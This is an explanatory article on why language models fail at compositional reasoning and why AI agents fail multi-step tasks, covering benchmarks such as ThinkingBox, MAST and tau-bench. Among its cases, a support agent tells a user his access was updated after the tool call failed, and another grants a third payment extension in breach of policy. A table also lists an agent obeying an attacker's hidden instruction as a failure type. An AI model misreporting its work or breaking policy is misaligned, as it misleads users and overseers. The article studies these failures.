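"Faith and Fate" tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. It represented each problem as a *computation graph*, in which each intermediate result is a point and arrows show which results are used to compute others. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the final digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The length of the longest path through the graph is the number of steps that must be done one after another.

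In early 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). To test whether training would help, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a size not in that data. Training it on step-by-step working as well as answers did not help it with larger problems.

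Their main evidence for pattern matching is that the partial computations in the model's working had appeared more often in the training data when its answer was right than when it was wrong. They call this *subgraph matching* because each partial computation is a piece of a larger graph. When the model correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, another size it had not practised, 82.3% of its solutions still contained at least one error in the working. It had evidently reached many of these answers by some route other than its written steps.

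The comparison shows only a correlation, and computations that are common in training may also be easier. Transformers can also sometimes solve problems longer than those they were trained on. Quanta Magazine describes work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 20 digits. When they marked each digit's position in the number, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the marks. This suggests that, at least for addition, much of the difficulty was keeping track of digits.

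The scores in *Faith and Fate* are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models that were not trained to produce long chains of thought, and an agent can do any multiplication exactly by running code. Hosseini and colleagues found that by 2024, GPT-4o could chain school math problems with little loss of accuracy.

Models still follow familiar patterns where they don't apply. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions that need similar reasoning but have different answers. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the altered versions they often confidently gave the memorised solution, which was no longer correct. Something similar may happen in AgentCoMa, where a neuron analysis by Alazraki and colleagues weakly suggested that models treat mixed questions as plain arithmetic.

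### A fixed number of layers

A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit on what a single layer can do. An example of the kind of task they studied is a prompt that names the mothers of n people, gives the professions of n women, and asks for the profession of John's mother.

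The proof involves three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only has to send one name, "Helen". Faye doesn't know which name matters, so she has to send her whole list. With n people and n possible professions, there are n^n possible lists, and identifying one of them takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists will produce the same message. Xavier can't tell those lists apart, so he will be wrong for some choice of John's mother.

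A single attention layer has the same problem. Each of its H attention heads computes a weighted average over the prompt. The part of the prompt that lists professions contributes only d numbers and a total weight to each average, each stored to p bits, so at most H(d + 1)p bits about the professions can reach the answer. If this is R bits less than n log₂ n, the layer gets at least a fraction R / (3n log₂ n) of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists.

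A layer with 32 heads, each producing 128 numbers of 16 bits, can pass on 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies to it only when the list has more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the layer must get at least 17% of questions wrong. The theorem therefore does not explain why a model would fail with three facts in its prompt.

Real models also have dozens of layers, so a later layer can look up the profession after an earlier one has found the mother. Peng and colleagues extended their argument to deeper networks only by assuming an unproven conjecture about computational complexity. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) removed that assumption in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Their task applies L functions in sequence, with each result forming part of the next function's input. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens,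 so the network cannot combine the functions as it reads. For long enough prompts, a network with L layers must be very large to solve the task, while one with L + 1 layers can be small.

This result shows that depth matters, but it does not rule out any practical model. It covers networks in which Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. With two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, and Hdp is far larger in any real network.

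Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer to answer two-hop questions perfectly, even when the prompt contained distracting facts. A lack of layers is therefore a poor explanation when a 32-layer model fails such a question. It is a more plausible explanation when a model has to answer a long chain without writing out the steps, as with the eight-fact questions in Yu and colleagues' study.

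Writing out the steps avoids the limit because every new token starts another pass through the network. The model can find John's mother in one pass, write "Helen", and look up her profession in the next. Chen, Peng and Wu prove that even a one-layer transformer can solve their chain of L functions if it writes L steps. But a model that can solve a problem in principle may not have learned to, as Haotian Ye, who worked on a related proof, told Quanta Magazine. Peng and colleagues also prove that a single layer may have to write far more tokens when the chain is long.

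### Interference from context

A model can also write out its steps and get one wrong even though it knows the relevant fact. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this a *context-sensitive factual hallucination*. They looked for it in the mathematical reasoning of two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

The researchers gave the models 2,500 problems. For each wrong answer, a much larger model found the mistaken step and judged whether it conflicted with the context or misstated a fact. It turned each misstated fact into a separate question, which the researchers gave to the small model on its own. They attributed the original mistake to missing knowledge if the small model answered this question incorrectly, and to interference from the context if it answered correctly.

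| Outcome for Qwen3-4B-Instruct | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Misstated a fact that it got right separately | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Did not know the fact | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Interference accounted for about 68% of the errors according to the first judge and 59% according to the second. Missing knowledge accounted for only about one in nine or one in eight.

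Run-to-run inconsistency may cause this diagnosis to overstate interference, just as it inflates the compositionality gap. If a model misstates a fact at random, it will probably get it right when asked again out of context, and the researchers would then blame the context for the error. To tell random slips from interference, researchers would have to repeat the question many times both in and out of context and compare the error rates.

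In a further, more convincing experiment, Hu and colleagues had a large model add irrelevant conditions to mathematics problems without changing the answers. On a set of school problems, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the Instruct model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the Thinking model. On two harder sets it fell by 6 to 8 points. Random slips would affect both versions of the problems equally, so the added text must have caused the extra errors, unless the rewriting accidentally changed some answers. But the distractions were in the question, so the experiment does not show that a model's own reasoning interferes in the same way.

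False statements in the context can do more damage than irrelevant ones. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted a false fact in a passage and then asked small models about it. With a 31-line passage, transformers repeated the false fact in 93.5% to 100% of cases, even when they had learned the true one. Users want some of this behavior, since a model asked about a document should usually answer from the document. During reasoning, though, the same tendency would lead a model to rely on its own earlier mistakes.

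Adding false context also makes larger models less accurate. *PHRBench* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy by 7.7% on average, by 12.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 16.9% for GPT-5.2. Stronger models lost more, but they also had more correct answers to lose because they got more questions right without the false context.

Context can also help a model recall a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) discusses the question "Where did Oasis play their first show?" A model might get this wrong in every direct attempt, then answer correctly after writing what it can recall about the band's early years in Manchester. This is the reverse of interference, because the model fails on the fact alone but succeeds during longer reasoning. It may partly explain why Meng and colleagues' model sometimes answered a whole question correctly after failing one of its parts.

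### Written steps, tools and contradictions

The order and number of the layers matter only for steps that a model doesn't write down. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the next pass can use the name from the first layer onwards. A search tool can also supply the name as text, and a program can carry out a chain of lookups without the model combining anything. But models rarely write down every step. An agent that issues a refund without first writing out its reasoning has to combine the customer's request and the company's rules inside the network.

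Pattern matching and interference can still cause errors when a model writes out its steps. If the model chooses the wrong calculation because a question resembles a familiar one, a calculator will only carry out that wrong calculation correctly. Interference may get worse, since each written step or tool result adds text that could mislead the model. In AgentCoMa, the models wrote out their reasoning and still fell 29 points short, so pattern matching and interference explain most of that shortfall better than anything about the layers does.

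The explanations also predict different contradictions. If a model fails because of the order or number of its layers, its direct answer will often disagree with the one it reaches step by step. If it is only guessing, its direct answers may also vary between runs. Both contradictions would result from the layer problem rather than cause the failure.

Pattern matching can produce consistent errors. When a puzzle has been altered, a model may still give the original puzzle's standard solution in every run, and majority voting would then select the wrong answer. The model's answers would conflict only if some rewording of the altered puzzle no longer triggered the standard solution.

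Interference involves contradiction by definition, since the model gets a fact right when asked for it alone but wrong in context. The context causes the first mistake, but later steps can build on that mistake once it is in the text. A contradiction within one chain of reasoning can therefore cause further errors.

A contradiction alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. In a 2023 study of compositional consistency, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 models often changed their final answers when the researchers replaced parts of a problem with the models' own answers to those parts. Trouble with the layers could produce that result, because the replacement leaves fewer steps to do internally. Interference could also produce it, because the replacement changes the surrounding text.

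## What goes wrong when agents carry out multi-step tasks?

An agent can fail for any of the reasons in the previous section. Because it acts, it can also fail in ways that a model that only answers questions cannot, such as calling the wrong tool or reporting that it finished work it never did.

### One request from start to finish

Daniel Wright works for a fictional bank and can view records in a program called the Admin Panel. He has just become a Customer Support Lead, and he asks the bank's support agent to let him edit records as well. His request is one of 507 tasks in ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. To handle it correctly, an agent has to:

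1. find the bank's policy on access and ask Daniel for any missing details
2. look up his job and his current access
3. remove the read-only access, grant the new access and confirm the change
4. record the change in a support ticket.

One agent got the first two steps right but then tried to grant the new access without removing the old. The tool returned an error because Daniel already had access to the program, but the agent told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." Daniel still couldn't edit anything, and the agent had not created a ticket.

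The agent chose a suitable tool and gave it the right email address, program and access level. But it left a step out of its plan and then treated a failed call as successful. Looking up Daniel's access again before replying would have exposed the mistake.

### Six groups of failures

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) sort agent failures into six groups. They collected more than sixty kinds of error from 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), then merged the kinds that overlapped. Daniel's request could go wrong in any of these six ways.

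| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent enters another employee's email address |
| Planning | It grants the access but forgets the ticket |
| Long tasks | After many steps, it loses track of which access he wanted |
| Coordination | It asks a second agent to open the ticket, without saying what for |
| Safety and security | It obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document |
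| Measurement | The test accepts the agent's message as proof of success |

This is a narrative review without a preregistered protocol, and the reviewers acknowledge that others might draw the groups differently. They built their groups from the categories in several of the papers, so some agreement with those papers was inevitable, though the reviewers find it reassuring.

### Calling tools

Function-calling tests give a model a request and a list of tools, then check the call it writes. Albayaydh and colleagues report that on one of the main tests, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, leading models do well on single-turn requests but much worse when they have to keep track of state over several turns or decide whether to use a tool at all. Their review gives no independence baseline, so some of the drop may only reflect the greater number of calls. A single-turn test could easily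 have missed the fault in Daniel's agent, which lay in how it responded to an error.

Models sometimes make bad tool calls because the user's request is incomplete. The review describes a test called NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing detail instead of asking the user for it. The resulting call can be valid but affect the wrong person.

### Planning under several constraints

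In TravelPlanner, an agent must write an itinerary that fits the user's budget and preferences and obeys commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. In 2024, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. In a later study, reported by The Decoder, GPT-4o scored 7.8% and o1-preview scored 15.6%. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which divides the planning among several agents, has since reached 52.7% with a model of only 8 billion parameters. The studies did not all use the same set-up, so only part of the rise may reflect better planning.

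Newer results on TravelPlanner do not clearly support Albayaydh and colleagues, who cite the benchmark as evidence that skill at the parts of a task does not add up to success on the whole. The 8-billion-parameter version of *HiMAP-Travel* satisfied 94.6% of individual commonsense checks, and 67.0% of its plans satisfied all eight commonsense rules. If its errors were unrelated, slightly fewer plans would have satisfied all eight, about 64% (0.946 to the eighth power).

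Plans that followed the commonsense rules were also more likely to meet the user's own constraints, which 66.1% of all plans met. If the two were unrelated, 44% of plans would have passed both, but 52.7% did.

However, this comparison can't rule out a problem with composition, because TravelPlanner scores each constraint on the finished plan. A model might reliably stay within a budget when that is its only task, but fail more often when it also has to choose a sensible route. Its budget score would then already include the difficulty of combining the two.

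### Chained web tasks

In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) tested agents on simple web tasks both separately and in combination. The combined tasks form a set of 50 called CompWoB, and each joins two to eight simple tasks with phrases such as "and then". For example, an agent might have to tick some boxes, enter a password and close a dialog window.

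| Type of agent | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts | 94.0% | 24.9% | 61% to 88% |
| Smaller models trained on the single tasks | 85.4% | 54.8% | 28% to 73% |

The baseline, which is the success rate expected from ordinary slips alone, is a range because the agents had to combine between two and eight tasks. The prompted agents scored far below this range, so ordinary slips can't explain their failures unless the combined tasks used unusually hard parts. The trained models' performance dropped much less, and ordinary slips could account for the whole drop. But the trained models were more sensitive to wording. When Furuta and colleagues gave the instructions in reverse order ("do B, after doing A"), performance fell by 23.8% for the trained models and 6.9% for the prompted ones.

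The 2023 models are long out of date, but a larger version of the test shows a similar pattern in somewhat newer small models. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026), GPT-4o mini succeeded on 97% of tasks with three components and 46% of those with eight. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%. If each component carried the same independent risk of error, the three-component scores would imply success rates on eight-component tasks of about 92% for GPT-4o mini and 65% for Qwen3-8B.

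The study's own test-time method raised the eight-component scores to 88% and 61%. Both are close to the baseline, so these models apparently had most of the skills they needed but failed to use them when a page contained many components.

### Finding the sources but missing the answer

Research agents have to find information and then combine it. To separate these two abilities, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*WebAggregator*, 2025) wrote 159 questions that require an agent to combine facts from several web pages, for example by comparing sets or calculating a statistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 28.3% of them correctly and GPT-5 answered 28.9%.

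In 38 runs, Claude visited every page it needed but answered only 42.1% of those questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 33.3% correctly in 30 such runs. Some agents misread the evidence or made assumptions it did not support. Others rounded a number too early and carried the error into later calculations, or failed to revise a line of reasoning after it went wrong.

Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that both retrieval and reasoning limit research agents, although they attribute the limit to reasoning rather than retrieval. Claude missed at least one of the reference pages in about three quarters of its runs, and its overall score implies that it got about 24% of those questions right, compared with 42% when it had seen all the pages. The samples are small, and the questions whose sources were easy to find may also have been easier to answer. The researchers also didn't test each reasoning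 step alone, so we don't know how many wrong answers came from a step that the model could not do at all.

### Handing work to another agent

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide up a task and send one another messages. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies seven such systems and presents a list of 14 failure types called MAST. The researchers developed the list from 150 trajectories using *grounded theory*, a social science method in which researchers develop categories as they read instead of starting with a fixed list.

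To test the definitions, annotators independently labelled five trajectories in each of three rounds, resolving disagreements as they went. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On systems that had not been used to develop the list, kappa was 0.79. This figure better indicates how well the definitions work elsewhere, because the 0.88 comes from a few trajectories and from people who had discussed the categories. When a language model labelled the failures, its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

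In the latest version of MAST, about 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from problems in checking the work. (Albayaydh and colleagues instead give 42%, 37% and 21%.) The most common type of failure was repeating completed steps, at 15.7%. Another 13.2% were mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its next action, which is a form of inconsistency within one trajectory.

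An agent working alone can contradict itself in this way too. In another ThinkingBox task, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay a bill. Company policy allowed customers like her two such arrangements a year. The agent looked up her history, wrote in a ticket that she had already had two, and then granted a third. None of its tool calls returned an error. The trajectory doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the limit or misapplied it, but its action conflicted with what it had just recorded.

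MAST does not fit every kind of team. It covers systems whose agents share a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that have different owners and keep their information private. Some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot happen in these teams, but new ones appear, such as an agent never finding out that another agent has an ability it needs.

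Adding a more capable agent can also create new failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) let agents consult a stronger model. On software tasks, agents often ignored the advice if they had not chosen when to ask for it.

### Checking the result

Daniel's agent sent a confident message after calling a tool that could have changed his access. Someone who looked only at the message and the tool calls might have counted the run as a success. ThinkingBox instead compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave. Li and colleagues used this comparison to measure how often failed runs looked successful, across 79,853 failures by 12 models.

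| Apparent evidence of success | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final message and no open question | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes data | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Suppose a company accepted every run that met all three conditions. The 12 models completed 41,827 runs correctly, so even if all of those met the conditions, 56% of the accepted runs would be failures. The proportion would be lower for the best models, because the 12 models together succeeded in only about a third of their runs.

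The database comparison also shows that 78% of failed runs had at least one field with the wrong value. In 43%, the agent made a change it should not have made, and in 25%, a required change was missing. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

The causes of these mistakes are less clear. Li and colleagues classified an average of 80% of each model's failures as "tool usage", and 96% for Claude Opus 5. But this label covers any run in which the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and it takes priority over the other labels. If an agent failed to recover from an error and then updated the wrong record, the run is labelled only as "tool usage". The high figure therefore does not mean that Opus 5 has trouble writing tool calls.

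Agents can also fail when they check their own work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent approved faulty work ("incorrect verification") in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs. The difference was also large for two other models. Part of the difference follows from the definition, since a run that ends in a wrong answer has more faulty work to approve.

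Labels like these also depend on who assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that multi-agent runs often fail without an error message, and that language models used as judges can assign different causes to a failure even when given the same output.

### Faults in the model, the scaffold and the benchmark

Researchers can test whether a failure comes from the model or from the software around it by changing one and keeping the other fixed. ThinkingBox gave every model the same instructions, tools and simulated users, yet the success rate in a single run ranged from 0.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 66.5% for Claude Opus 5. Most of that range must come from the models, although the shared setup may suit some of them better than others.

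Changing the scaffold can also matter a good deal. Cemri and colleagues redesigned a multi-agent system while keeping the same model, and raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. *StateM* (2026) reached 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, by improving the scaffold. One of its rules lets the agent retry only if the failure was probably temporary, and then requires it to check the result afresh. Another makes the agent decide which items a task covers before it writes to several systems, so that the systems don't end up with different lists.

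A rule like the first might have kept Daniel's request from failing. We could blame the model for misreporting an error, or the scaffold for letting the model reply before the error was resolved, and fixing either could have prevented the failure.

Some recorded failures and successes result from flaws in the benchmark. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a re-analysis of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. Some SWE-bench tasks gave away the solution, and others had tests too weak to catch a wrong repair. After these flaws were corrected, one agent's score fell from about 12.5% to about 4%.

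ThinkingBox can overcount or undercount agents' failures. It counts technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures by the agent. In 477 of its 507 tasks, it doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so an agent can pass while misreporting what it did.

It also defines success from the company's point of view, not the customer's. In one task, a customer asks about the status of her ticket for a missing parcel. The agent finds the ticket and describes it correctly, and she replies, "Thanks, that solves it." The run still fails because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold, which it did not do.

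### Where agents have improved

Agents now reliably choose and fill in single tool calls, and they have become much better at using websites. On WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of several kinds of site, the best reported score rose from about 14% in 2023 to 61.7% in early 2025, compared with about 78% for people. Albayaydh and colleagues judge that coding agents have also made real progress, even after corrections for faulty tests.

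They see the clearest gains on short, narrow and well-specified tasks. More recent results suggest broader progress, since a small model can now pass about half of TravelPlanner, which requires meeting many constraints at once. Training on whole tasks also helps. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in ThinkingBox, rewarding it only when the final outcome was correct, and its single-run success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which had no such training, scored 58.3%.

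## How often can an agent repeat its own success?

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent for a refund, and the agent approves it in three out of five identical attempts. A benchmark that runs each task once would record a success or a failure depending on luck. Over hundreds of tasks, the luck mostly cancels out and the average score is about right. But two agents with the same average can fail in different ways, like the imaginary Systems A and B in the first section. A company can avoid giving an agent the tasks it always fails, but this doesn't help if the agent might fail at any task.

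### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench in 2024 to measure this. It has 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules then allow only one correct outcome. As in ThinkingBox, the software checks the final database against the correct one. It also checks that the agent told her both amounts.

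GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2% of its runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 (the chance of success in all of eight runs) was below 25%. This is low, but far higher than the pass^8 of about 2% it would have had if every task had the same 61.2% chance of success. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and weak on others.

The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from customers wording the same request differently. Pass^8 on τ-bench therefore measures more than consistency across runs on identical input, and is closer to what a real shop needs.

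Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. In τ²-bench, the customer also has to act, for example while troubleshooting a phone. τ³-bench adds voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. When Sierra launched the bank tasks, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of them, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, has since recorded 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score on voice calls rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for models working in text.

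These headline scores are averages over runs, not pass^k, but pass^8 can't be higher than the average or lower than the average's eighth power.

| Test | Best reported average | Possible range of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, phone support | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% to 99% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 80.0% (GPT-5.1) | 17% to 80% |
| τ³-bench, voice | 67% (Grok Voice) | 4% to 67% |
| τ³-bench, bank | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | 0.5% to 51% |

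The phone support score comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard, and the airline score from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, as of 20 November 2026. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time is necessarily reliable on that test. On the bank tasks, an agent's average score shows almost nothing about its reliability. Sierra says some lower-scoring models were much more consistent on those tasks than higher-scoring ones.

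### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
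| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (confidence is higher on successes than on failures); Brier score (both together) |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations |

Each robustness metric is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

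The consistency metrics compare repeated runs of the same task:

- Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 for zero or five successes, 0.36 for one or four, and 0.04 for two or three.
- Consistency in the mix of actions is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs. The divergence is 0 if two runs use each type of action in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no type in common.
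- Consistency in the order of actions is 1 minus the average edit distance. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list.
- Resource consistency is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or number of calls divided by its mean, averaged over those resources.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

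They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The live version, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, also has 15 agents. Neither covers Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which appear in the ThinkingBox results.

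One of the two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks because an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50. Every model that allowed it ran at a temperature of zero.

The latest version also corrects two faults. First, the original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so the preprint's figures are too low. Second, some agents could find GAIA's answers, either in a file that the scaffold had left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both sources and tested four newer models.

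### Small gains in reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 79.5%. Overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89 between the two models, and nearly two thirds of that gain came from predictability. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829.

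The gain in predictability may partly come from higher accuracy. Nearly all the models were badly overconfident on τ-bench, and an agent that always reports 95% confidence becomes better calibrated just by succeeding more often. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, is harder to improve this way. It rose from 0.57 to 0.72 between the two models on τ-bench (guessing would give 0.5), but on GAIA newer models generally did no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

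Safety improved more clearly. GPT-4o reviewed the trajectories and flagged at least one violation of the airline's rules in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's tasks and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Across the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs differ more. The result is probably also partly due to weak models failing many tasks every time, which the metric counts as consistent. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both score 0.84 for outcome consistency.

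### Different paths to the same result

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary their order. On GAIA, the 15 agents score between 0.71 and 0.90 for the mix of actions and between 0.53 and 0.79 for the order.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the published definitions the score for order can never be higher than the score for the mix. Suppose one run searches twice, reads a page and calculates, and another searches, reads, searches again and calculates. The mix is identical and scores 1, but matching the order takes two substitutions in a list of four, so order scores 0.5. Only the size of the difference could reflect how agents behave, and that is hard to interpret because the two scales measure distance differently.

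A varied path may be harmless if the outcome is right, and the GAIA scores give this some support. One agent is among the steadiest in the order of its steps (0.78) but among the least steady in its outcomes (0.58), while the most accurate agent has a fairly unsteady order (0.61) and very steady outcomes. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between steadiness of order and steadiness of outcome is about 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful, such as when an agent is brainstorming or meets an unexpected obstacle, and they let users leave these metrics out.

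But an agent can reach the correct outcome through unacceptable steps. It could change the right booking after skipping the identity check, and a test that looks only at the database would pass it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this about τ-bench, where an agent can issue a correct refund without first getting the customer's confirmation. The steps also determine the cost. Repeated attempts at the same task used very different amounts of computing, especially on GAIA, which makes a service hard to budget for even when every answer is right.

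### Sensitivity to wording

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of dates and field names, and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed, and on GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of theirs. Paraphrases reduced accuracy more. Some agents kept all of their accuracy, but others kept as little as 66%.

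The scores can't go above 1, so random variation between runs can only lower them, and even a model unaffected by wording might score a little below 1. But this variation can't explain most of the difference, because it would also have lowered the scores for broken tools.

On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on what it finds.

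### Random and systematic failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into *bias*, the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and *variance*, the tendency to give different answers:

error = bias² + variance

It calls the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Failures due mostly to bias would look like a system consistently pursuing the wrong goal, while those due mostly to variance would look like industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew larger.

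The same split applies to an agent that either passes or fails a task. If it succeeds with probability p, its error is 1 − p, which equals (1 − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the variance, and it is also the chance that one run succeeds and the next fails.

This share can be calculated from the leaderboard's τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but these scores fit only three (79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs on each of 26 tasks). With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for outcome consistency and any other task scores 1. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 therefore means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results.

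| Model | Success rate | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed in all three runs | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 7 | 16 to 18 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 6 | 7 or 8 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 5 | 2 or 3 | 31% |

From Haiku to GPT-5.5, nearly all the progress came from tasks that the weaker model never solved. The number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed, and with only 26 tasks a difference of one or two could be chance. So a growing share of the remaining failures is random, although most of GPT-5.5's error is still systematic. The calculation may understate the variance because it doesn't distinguish between an agent that makes the same mistake three times and one that fails differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* makes this distinction based on which wrong answer a model picks.

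An agent that relies on common sense instead of the rules it is given will tend to break the same unusual rule repeatedly. τ-bench's shop, for example, lets an agent exchange items from an order only once, so the agent has to list every item the customer wants to exchange before it calls the tool. In one run, GPT-4o exchanged the first item immediately and could no longer exchange the second. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's rules from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it was mostly relying on common sense.

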